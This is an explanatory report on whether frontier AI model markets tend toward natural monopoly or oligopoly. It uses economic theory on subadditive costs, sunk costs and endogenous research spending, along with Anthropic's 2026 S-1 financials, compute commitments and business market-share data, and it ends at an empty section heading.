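# Will frontier AI markets concentrate like utilities, and what remedies exist?

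## What makes a market a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. John Stuart Mill wrote of natural monopolies in 1848, and economists have since applied the idea to railways, telephone networks, power lines, and gas and water pipes. In the United States and elsewhere, the idea became a main argument for letting a single company serve an area while a regulator controls its prices.

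Some economists and lawyers now expect AI markets to concentrate as utilities did. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the best current capability, spend very large sums on training a model and far less on each answer it gives. Tejas Narechania, a law professor, argued in 2022 that this pattern of costs points towards natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, largely because they think rivals can copy a leading model's abilities cheaply within months. The dispute is partly about the facts of AI and partly about what counts as a natural monopoly.

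### The formal test

Fixed cost is what a firm must spend before its first sale, and marginal cost is what each additional unit adds. Suppose that laying a water main under a street costs $1 million, and treating and pumping the water costs $1 per cubic metre. A company that sells a million cubic metres spends $2 million, or $2 per cubic metre. If a second company lays its own main and takes half the customers, each company spends $1.5 million. The same water now costs $3 million in total, because the companies have spent an extra $1 million on a second main that nobody needed.

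Economists state the test in terms of a cost function, C(Q), which gives the lowest total cost at which one firm can make a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive at Q when

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2) whenever Q1 + Q2 = Q,

and the same must hold for a split among three or more firms. Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, adds that a natural monopoly must pass this test at every level of output that customers might demand. The water main passes, because one company pays for a single main and two companies pay for two, however they divide the street.

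When a market includes several products, it is a natural monopoly only if there are also economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make two products for less than two specialist firms could. Without them, costs are not subadditive, even if producing more of the whole bundle would lower its average cost. AI models seem to have strong economies of scope. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, note that a single model can copyedit, plan holidays, check computer code and give health advice, so a lab can spread the cost of training it over many lines of business.

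### Why a high fixed cost is not enough

Goldstein and Salib illustrate the problem with a ping-pong ball factory. If one factory could make all the balls the world wanted, building a second would be a waste. But a factory can reach capacity, and once it does, a rival may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the incumbent.

Joskow gives a numerical example. Let a plant's total cost be 1 + q², where 1 is the fixed cost and q² is the running cost of making q units. If demand is 1.2 units, one firm can meet it for 2.44, while two firms splitting the output would spend 2.72. If demand is 2 units, one firm spends 5 and two firms spend 4. One firm is cheaper until demand reaches the square root of two, about 1.41 units. The same technology is therefore a natural monopoly in a small market but not in a larger one. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, gives a simpler example in which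 a plant is most efficient at 10,000 units and the industry sells 30,000, so the market has room for three firms.

Unlike a factory, a trained model never reaches capacity, because the lab can copy it onto as many chips as it can rent, although the chips themselves do fill up. Its training cost therefore behaves more like the cost of the water main than that of the ping-pong factory, and two labs that train equivalent models duplicate an expense at any level of demand. That duplication matters less as demand grows. If the water company sold 100 million cubic metres through its main, a second main would raise the total cost from $101 million to $102 million, about 1 percent. A rival that lowered prices or improved the service by even a little more than that would be worth the extra cost. Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that the fixed cost of a model is likewise small next to the market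 it serves.

Whether a market is a natural monopoly also depends on how the market is defined. Joskow notes that a gas company may exhaust its economies of scale at, say, 3 million customers, yet laying two sets of pipes down the same street would still be very costly. A country can therefore have dozens of gas companies even though each street is served by only one.

### Sunk costs and contestability

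The cost test identifies how many firms can supply a market at the lowest total cost, but not how many will survive or what they will charge. To explain those outcomes, Joskow looks to sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by selling the asset or moving it to another use. A water company's buried pipes are largely a sunk cost, whereas an airline can move its aircraft to a different route.

Where no costs are sunk, even a single supplier may have little market power. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this theory of contestable markets in 1982. In a perfectly contestable market, entry and exit are free. If the only water company charged $2.50 when its average cost was $2, a newcomer could offer $2.40, take the customers, and leave without losing its investment when the price fell. The threat of entry alone keeps the price at $2, which is the best a regulator could achieve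 if it had to let the company cover its costs and could set only one price per unit.

Few industries with heavy fixed costs come close to letting a firm recover its investment when it leaves. *The Effect of Sunk Costs in Telecommunications Regulation* uses the example of fibre-optic networks, which an owner cannot dig up and use elsewhere if returns disappoint. Once a water main is in the ground, the incumbent's best response to an entrant may be to cut its price towards the $1 it costs to pump the water, and a firm that expects this may never enter. Or two firms may both build and fight a war of attrition, with prices near marginal cost until one gives up. The survivor then charges a monopoly price, and other firms stay out to avoid another war. Joskow finds this pattern repeatedly in the early years of electricity distribution, railways, urban transit and cable television. Low prices and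 heavy losses during such a war are therefore weak evidence that a market will stay competitive.

Sunk costs can also make a market less concentrated, however. Marvin Lieberman, in *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, studied 31 chemical products and found that, for a given market size and cost of entry, products with a higher ratio of sunk to variable cost had more producers. He argues that sunk costs are also a barrier to exit, because a firm that cannot recover its money by leaving may as well keep producing.

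### Other routes to concentration

A market can end up with few suppliers even if it fails the cost test.

Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, as with telephones and social media. They are economies of scale on the demand side, whereas a natural monopoly arises from average costs that fall with size. Korinek and Vipra consider network effects weak for AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else signs up. More users also generate more data, which indirectly benefits everyone by improving the model, but Korinek and Vipra do not regard user data as the main source of improvement.

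Switching costs are whatever a customer loses by changing supplier, such as money, time, stored data or familiarity. They protect a firm that already has customers, whatever its production costs. They also affect how long network effects last. Goldstein and Salib cite MySpace, which quickly lost its users once Facebook offered an alternative that was easy to join. Where people can use several services at once, a large network need not shut out smaller ones.

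Endogenous sunk costs are unrecoverable spending on quality, usually research or advertising, that firms choose to raise as the market grows. John Sutton's theory of these costs is perhaps the most relevant to AI, because it predicts a market with a few firms without requiring a single winner. Sheldon explains the reasoning with a standard model in which firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce. With N firms in a market where customers spend S, each firm earns S/N² before paying its entry cost. Firms enter until that profit just covers the cost. If entry costs $1 billion, the market has room for four firms when customers spend $16 billion and eight when they spend $64 billion.

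When firms can spend to improve quality, a larger market makes it worth spending more on research to win customers, and rivals must match the spending or lose them. If this competition raises each firm's spending from $1 billion to $4 billion while the market grows from $16 billion to $64 billion, the market still supports four firms, because the higher research spending leaves no room for new ones. Sutton's result sets only a minimum level of concentration, so it does not rule out a monopoly.

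The prediction holds only if research keeps raising what customers will pay and progress in one line of research draws customers away from the others. If the returns to research diminish quickly, growth brings in new firms again. An industry can spend heavily on research and remain fragmented if its firms work on separate technical problems for separate groups of buyers.

Shaked and Sutton's *Natural Oligopolies* (1983) describes markets that support only a few firms however large they grow. It assumes that all buyers agree on which product is better, and that a better product costs only slightly more per unit to make. Price competition among the best products then drives their prices so low that no buyer wants a worse one at any price that covers its unit cost. Once the market has a certain number of firms, neither growth nor a lower fixed cost makes room for another. If unit costs rise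 steeply with quality, some buyers prefer the cheaper product and this limit can disappear. AI buyers face this choice between quality and price whenever a more capable model costs more to run.

The evidence for Sutton's theory comes from ordinary industries. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) compared supermarkets, which compete by investing in larger stores and wider ranges, with small grocery stores, which compete mainly on location. In the largest local markets, the minimum combined share of the top four supermarket firms stayed above 30 percent, while for grocery stores it fell below 10 percent. The supermarket minimum barely changed between 1972 and 1998. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996)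 tested the theory across a wider set of markets and found support for most of its predictions.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is market share, either the leader's or the combined share of the top four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so if the two smallest of the four firms merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

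The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares, depends heavily on who counts as a separate firm. Korinek and Vipra reported that at the end of 2023 OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft received 30 percent, and that both relied on OpenAI's models. The two companies add 1,521 + 900 = 2,421 to the index if they are counted separately, but 69², or 4,761, if they are counted as a single source of models. The index also describes a market at one moment, so it cannot distinguish a leader that has held its position for decades from one that took it last month.

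### The AI stack and what a frontier lab sells

Economists and regulators often divide the AI industry into layers, called the AI stack. The bottom layer is chips, and Nvidia is the dominant supplier of those used to train and run models. The second is cloud computing, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the use of chips in their data centres. The third is the models themselves, made by labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The top layer is applications that use the models, such as coding tools, office software and customer-service systems.

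Frontier labs mostly sell inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Consumers typically pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot. Businesses and software developers more often connect their own programs to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a syllable. The price of each token has to cover the computing power used to produce it and, if the lab is to last, part of the cost of training. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so a lab can face competition from a free product.

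Many companies work at more than one layer, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and builds them into its office software. Integration can lower costs by removing a profit margin at each step. It can also let a firm use its control of an input or a sales channel to shut out rivals, which is called foreclosure.

### Five questions for comparing industries

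Telephone service, cloud computing and seeds have each passed through some of these situations. Five questions allow a comparison between them and AI.

1. How large is the fixed cost compared with demand? This ratio determines how much a second supplier wastes.

2. How long does the asset last? A long-lived asset protects its owner for decades. Goldstein and Salib imagine a nineteenth century in which the cost of laying rail halved every eight months: a few years after the first line opened, a competitor could have built another for a fraction of the price.

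3. Can one firm serve everyone? It may run out of capacity, or customers may want different things. Some people pay for two chatbots because one writes better code and the other is better at mathematics.

4. How costly is switching? If customers can leave easily, a firm with a large share today may not keep it.

5. Who controls the inputs that rivals need? William Sharkey, in *Natural monopoly and subadditivity of costs* (1982), did not count a monopoly as natural if it rests on control of essential inputs, on patents or on unfair practices. A firm in that position may be no cheaper than its rivals would be, and opening up the input could be enough to let them in.

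## Does frontier AI have the costs of a utility?

Like a water company, a frontier lab spends most of its money before it serves a customer, and each customer then costs little to serve. But a water main lasts for decades, while a lab has to pay for new research every year, and the leading labs' spending on computing power has been growing three- or fourfold annually. These costs suggest a market with a few large labs rather than one, although much depends on how fast demand keeps growing.

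### Where a lab's money goes

Few labs have published their accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic did when it applied for a US listing in October. The research group Epoch AI compared the two Chinese companies' 2025 spending with Anthropic's, which it estimated from reports in The Information, a technology news site. "Compute" here means computing power, which labs mostly rent.

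| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Research compute | $4,100m (42% of spending) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Inference | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900m (30%), including other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | counted with staff | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |

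The Anthropic column is the least certain, because it relies on the company's own projections from December 2025 and on a reported gross margin.

Research compute is a fixed cost because the lab pays for its experiments however many people use the finished model. Researchers' salaries are also fixed, though a lab needs more sales and support staff as it gains customers. Data is largely a fixed cost too. It has no row of its own, partly because labs generate some of their training data with models, which adds to the research compute bill. Inference is the main cost that rises with each request.

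The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of the cost of developing it, though people often quote the cost of that run as the cost of the model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, other research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 12 percent of research compute at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Denain and Wu calculated these shares by estimating how many calculations each published model needed and what it would cost to rent chips to do them. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without one family of video models, but all three companies spent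 most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

A second supplier has to pay for its own final training run, but it can skip many of the failed experiments if it learns from the leader which ideas work. On the OpenAI figures, matching a model could then cost closer to $500 million than $5 billion. If followers save money this way, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than they do at the frontier. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

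### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company filed it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter figures. The 2026 figures are interim and unaudited. Those for the first quarter below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

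| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7bn | $1.0bn | –$0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Anthropic's net loss for the first half was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but it has little to do with the cost of making AI. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of the loss is an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that convert into the company's shares.

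The cost of serving customers matters most in judging whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on the tokens it served to customers in the first half of 2026, 135 percent more than a year earlier. Revenue over the same period rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. Anthropic spent about 88 cents on serving customers for each dollar of sales in early 2025 and about 15 cents in early 2026. Accounting may explain some of the fall, since the same chips can run experiments and serve customers, and the company has to decide how to divide their cost. But a drop this large is hard to explain without a real fall in the cost of inference relative to its price.

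Research cost Anthropic far more than answering customers' requests. Kahn puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs for research and development at $9.7 billion for the half-year. That cannot all be compute, because the whole company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion probably includes research staff. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for customers from the compute total leaves at least $6.5 billion for other compute, presumably mostly research. Anthropic therefore spent about $4 on research and development for every $1 it spent answering customers' requests, or up to about $2.70 counting only compute.

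In the third quarter, however, Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under its multi-year contracts. It blamed the quarter's operating loss mainly on this and on $2 billion of non-cash charges from matching donations. When customers want more compute than a lab has reserved, additional requests cost more to serve. Anthropic's marginal cost that quarter was therefore neither low nor constant, although economists usually treat the marginal cost of software as both.

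### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic owns little of the equipment it uses and buys its capacity through contracts. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet started came to $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Reporters have given very different totals for its capacity contracts.

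Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in October, so each writer had to choose which contracts to add up. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, highlighted $441 billion. Kahn gave $475 billion, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range starting at $542 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote of roughly $800 billion. Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion in its November amendment and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

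| Total | What it counts | Does Anthropic owe it even if it leaves the capacity idle? |
|---|---|---|
| $276bn | Minimum spending with Google ($121.3bn), Amazon ($110.0bn) and Microsoft ($44.9bn) | Yes, as the suppliers deliver the capacity |
| $441bn | The non-cancellable 70 percent of seven service contracts and equipment leases worth $630bn | Yes, by Tully's count |
| $475bn | Cloud purchases, including up to $120.5bn from SpaceXAI and deals with Nscale and Lambda | Much of it |
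| $542bn to $567bn | $417bn of signed deals plus an estimated $125bn to $150bn for capacity on Google's chips from 2028 to 2031 | Not the estimate, which depends on delivery and price |
| Up to $750bn | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Partly |
| $900.9bn | All purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 | Some of it |

The $276 billion is the firmest figure for what Anthropic owes regardless of use. Anthropic pays it only as the suppliers deliver capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Using less than expected does not release Anthropic from the minimum (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It can leave an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

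The agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, are easier to cancel. Either side can do so on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic may never spend most of the $120.5 billion. Tully's $441 billion is a reasonable estimate of the spending Anthropic could not avoid under the October filing, and $900.9 billion is the upper limit of its signed commitments.

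Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that the company's annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments. Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

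Under these contracts, whether compute is a fixed or marginal cost depends on the time period. Once a lab has promised to pay for a chip, answering one more request on it costs almost nothing until the chip is full. Nearly all of Anthropic's compute is therefore a fixed cost over a single quarter. Over several years, the lab can match its capacity to demand, so inference becomes a variable cost again.

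Whether AI is a natural monopoly should be judged over the long run. Two labs that split the market would each need about half the inference chips, so the second lab would not duplicate those, but it would duplicate research.

Short-run costs still matter for prices. If a lab has idle chips that it must pay for anyway, it gains from almost any sale. If several labs have idle chips at once, they may push prices well below what they need to cover research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, to avoid being left with idle chips it has to pay for.

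Compute is also easier to reuse than a buried pipe. SpaceXAI trains its own models, yet it rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, a competitor. If a lab failed, other companies could therefore use much of its compute, which is its largest cost, but its research spending could not be reused.

### The case that one lab will supply the market

Three works argue from costs like these that AI may tend towards monopoly, or ask whether it does. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, published before ChatGPT's release, Narechania wrote about machine learning in general. Developers have to pay for data, computing power and scarce experts before they can sell anything, but each further prediction costs very little. He thought data from users would strengthen the leader's position.

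Korinek and Vipra make a similar argument about large language models. They trace the cost of a model to compute, data and talent, and describe economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market in future, though they found fierce competition among the labs when they wrote. As each generation of models costs more to develop, fewer companies can afford to keep competing.

In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of the research institute RAND compared the market with the textbook signs of a natural monopoly, which include high upfront costs, average costs that fall as output grows, and savings from making several products together.

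Anthropic's accounts fit these signs well. Research and development costs about four times as much as serving customers. Serving costs have fallen sharply relative to sales, and businesses use the same family of models for coding, accounting and much else.

A rough calculation shows how wasteful a second supplier could look. Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on research and serving in the first half of 2026, including $9.7 billion on research and development. If two labs had each spent that $9.7 billion and split Anthropic's customers between them, their combined spending would have been $21.8 billion, or 80 percent more. The second water main in the earlier example added only 50 percent.

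The argument that rising costs will shut out rivals is weaker, at least for now. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) examines how Anthropic pays for its expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the frontier. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and its cloud suppliers have offered it further finance. A newcomer without a leading model would find such terms much harder to get, so this evidence bears more on whether existing labs can stay in the market than on whether new ones can enter it.

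### Fixed cost against demand

Goldstein and Salib reply that the importance of a high fixed cost depends on demand. Suppose that developing a model costs $10 billion and supplying each unit of service costs $5. If customers buy 5 billion units, a single firm spends $35 billion, or $7 a unit. Two firms that each sell half together spend $45 billion, or $9 a unit. If the market grows to 50 billion units and developing a model still costs $10 billion, the average cost is $5.20 a unit with one firm and $5.40 with two.

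| Each firm's fixed cost | Units sold | One firm's average cost | Two equal firms' average cost | Extra cost of two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 5bn | $7.00 | $9.00 | 29% |
| $10bn | 50bn | $5.20 | $5.40 | 4% |
| $100bn | 50bn | $7.00 | $9.00 | 29% |

If F is the fixed cost and Q is the total number of units sold, a second firm adds F/Q to the average cost. One firm is therefore cheaper in every row, so the market meets the formal test for natural monopoly even at 50 billion units. But at that volume, with a fixed cost of $10 billion, a second firm adds 20 cents per unit. Customers would therefore pay less with two firms charging their average cost than with a monopolist charging more than 20 cents above its own.

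If labs spend ten times as much on research when the market is ten times as large, as in the last row, the second firm still adds $2 to the cost of each unit, as it did in the smaller market.

In the same example, the cost per unit also depends on how long the model stays on sale. If customers buy 5 billion units a year and the model sells for a year, its $10 billion cost adds $2 to each unit. If a better model replaces it after three months, the lab has to recover the $10 billion from 1.25 billion units, which adds $8 to each. Models age quickly. Mowshowitz's explanation for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter includes three versions of its Opus model that users disliked (4.7, 4.8 and 5) and a rival's model that impressed them. The industry's long-lived assets belong to other companies. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip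 leases, and other labs can also buy power and rent data centres.

Although each model has a short lifetime, a lab carries techniques, data and staff from one to the next, so part of its research outlasts any single product. This makes it hard to say which sales should cover the cost of which research, and the choice makes a large difference.

Anthropic's research compute cost an estimated $4.1 billion in 2025, about 12 percent of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of 2026, it spent at least $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers, about 40 percent of its revenue in that period. Comparing research spending with later revenue favours Goldstein and Salib, since by that measure a second lab would have duplicated a fairly small expense. Comparing it with current revenue favours Narechania. The two measures are far apart for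 a lab growing this fast, but they would converge if growth slowed.

### Which case the evidence supports

The choice between the last two rows of the table depends on whether research spending rises with the market. Total spending on compute has risen about as fast as revenue. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending has quadrupled each year, while OpenAI's has tripled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI will spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure.

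*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) measures revenue by run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. OpenAI's run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, so its sales and compute bill grew at about the same pace.

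This looks much more like the row in which the fixed cost reaches $100 billion than the one in which it stays at $10 billion. The match is imperfect because total compute includes inference, which would grow with sales anyway. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough separation of research from inference. Its research compute grew from an estimated $4.1 billion in 2025 to at least $6.5 billion in six months, about three times the earlier annual rate, while its revenue grew about sevenfold on the same basis. Research compute therefore fell from about 91 to 40 cents per dollar of revenue, though some of that drop came from Anthropic overtaking OpenAI rather than from growth in the whole market. In the third quarter, total compute rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, which reversed part of the gain.

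The evidence thus falls between the two rows but closer to the one with rising research costs, a pattern Sutton called endogenous sunk costs. Such costs make a weaker case for a single supplier than a utility's costs do. A water company needs its main to deliver any water at all, whereas labs choose to spend $100 billion instead of $10 billion largely because their rivals are doing the same.

A monopolist would face less of that pressure. The comparison between $7 and $9 assumes that it would still spend $100 billion on research. It might instead spend $10 billion, sell an inferior model, and charge more than its cost of $5.20. Unlike a second water main, the second lab's $100 billion of research is not all waste, because the two labs may discover different things or build models that suit different customers.

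The costs therefore fit a forecast of a few frontier labs, each with a very large research budget, better than a forecast of one. Anthropic earned an adjusted operating profit in the second and third quarters of 2026 while competing with at least one rival of similar size, so the market can already nearly support more than one such budget. The adjusted figure is generous, though, because it leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the company's owners.

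This forecast depends on demand. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters, after more than doubling the quarter before, and Williams raises the possibility that demand for its coding tool and other products is nearing saturation. If two labs each spent $100 billion on research, expecting to sell 50 billion units between them, but sold only 25 billion, their average cost would be $13 a unit. A single lab that spent $100 billion on research and sold all 25 billion units would have an average cost of $9. Labs that had to pay for their chips either way would have good reason to cut prices rather than leave the market. The result could be a war of attrition, like those Joskow found in the early railways, that leaves a single survivor.

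## Is one lab pulling ahead, or do rivals keep catching up?

Anthropic and OpenAI receive most business spending on AI models in late 2026, and the market is more concentrated than it was a year ago, but the leader has changed. OpenAI was more than twice Anthropic's size in the summer of 2025, Anthropic passed it in 2026, and by some measures OpenAI has since started to catch up. Other developers match new abilities within months and sell them for far less, yet customers still spend most of their money on the newest models, so a lab can earn a lot from a short lead. The main reason to think leads will grow longer is that labs now use their own models to speed up research.

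### Market shares in late 2026

Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and bill-paying software, counts each month how many of its business customers pay each AI company. The sample covers more than 70,000 US businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
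| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The October 2025 figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and the October 2026 figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Anthropic first led in April, as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported.

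Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses. Marshall (2026) points out in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that the index leaves out large enterprises that manage their spending through other companies. It also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. A business counts once whether it spends $20 a month or $2 million.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in *2026* (2026) how much enterprises pay for API access, which lets their own software send requests to a model. Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. On these figures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100, far above the US agencies' threshold of 1,800.

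Menlo Ventures' figures give Anthropic 64 percent of its combined API sales with OpenAI. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic, but the two companies' total revenue gives a similar picture, with Anthropic taking roughly 60 percent of their combined run rate in August 2026. Its share of API sales would be expected to be somewhat higher, because OpenAI earns more of its money from consumers. A year earlier, OpenAI was ahead. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, Rijo reports, which is a pace of about $5.5 billion a year, when OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion.

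Surveys of what companies build with can give a very different ranking. In August 2026 the news site VentureBeat asked enterprises with at least 100 employees which company's software was their main platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). The table compares the answers with the other two measures.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses on Ramp that pay the company, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.5% (January) |
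| Enterprise spending on model APIs, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Enterprises naming it as their main agent platform, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Only 162 enterprises answered the VentureBeat question, and they chose to take part. Microsoft led the survey in the spring and again in July, Anthropic led in June, and OpenAI led in August. Marshall attributes such shifts partly to changes in the sample and treats the August result as a snapshot. Still, most respondents were mid-sized companies outside the technology industry, a group the other two measures may cover poorly. Google does much better among these respondents.

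OpenAI is much stronger in the consumer market than its share of business spending suggests. Goldstein and Salib cite a count of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026.

Market shares are also a poor guide to how secure a leader is. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Aoki, an economist at the Japan Fair Trade Commission, proposes that regulators judge AI markets by several indicators: market power, how easily firms enter and grow, how much they innovate, whether their rankings change, how easily customers switch, and who has access to strategic inputs. Regulators would weight these indicators differently for different technologies and at different times.

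### How easily customers switch

Many businesses pay more than one lab. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for some AI product, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 – 56.8), which is half of those paying for AI. A year earlier, at most 14.3 percent could have paid both, because only 14.3 percent paid Anthropic. The share paying both at least doubled, though Ramp changed its methods to track vendors better, which may explain some of the increase.

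Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* asked in early 2026 whether Anthropic was growing at OpenAI's expense, but did not name a winner. By October, customer numbers suggested that Anthropic was mostly not taking customers from OpenAI. Anthropic's share had tripled in a year while OpenAI's had risen by almost five points, and most of Anthropic's new customers had either never paid for AI before or kept paying OpenAI as well.

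Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found the same habit among software developers using OpenRouter, a service that lets them send requests to many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, and their use settled within weeks. Some releases mainly brought in new users, while others took them from competing models, and applications commonly used several models at once. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for their makers to keep some pricing power. OpenRouter makes switching easy, though, so its users probably switch more than most developers.

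A customer that pays two labs can shift spending between them without cancelling either, and spending has shifted faster than the number of customers. Marshall reports that spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September 2026, for the first time since February 2024. In the same month, a Ramp chart showed businesses spending more on Astra, OpenAI's top model, than on Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic still led in the number of businesses paying, by 2.9 points in Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, published in the summer, and by 4.2 points in October.

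According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses on Ramp provide 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn there, and most of them are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. About 250 Anthropic customers each spent more than $10 million over a year. Companies that spend this much can afford to test every new model against the old one, so a lab's share of revenue is less secure than its customer list suggests.

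Anthropic's own figures look better for the incumbent. It reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September, meaning that its customers from a year earlier, including any who had since left, were spending about nine times as much as a group. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. This is strong evidence that few large customers left altogether, but weaker evidence that they could not have left, since nearly every AI supplier's existing customers were spending more.

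Switching may become harder as companies build agents on one lab's software. In the VentureBeat survey, 69 percent of the enterprises that had OpenAI's agent tools used them as their main platform, compared with 38 percent of those that had Anthropic's. A company has more to rebuild if it leaves its main platform than if it drops a tool it was trying out.

### The case that leads do not last

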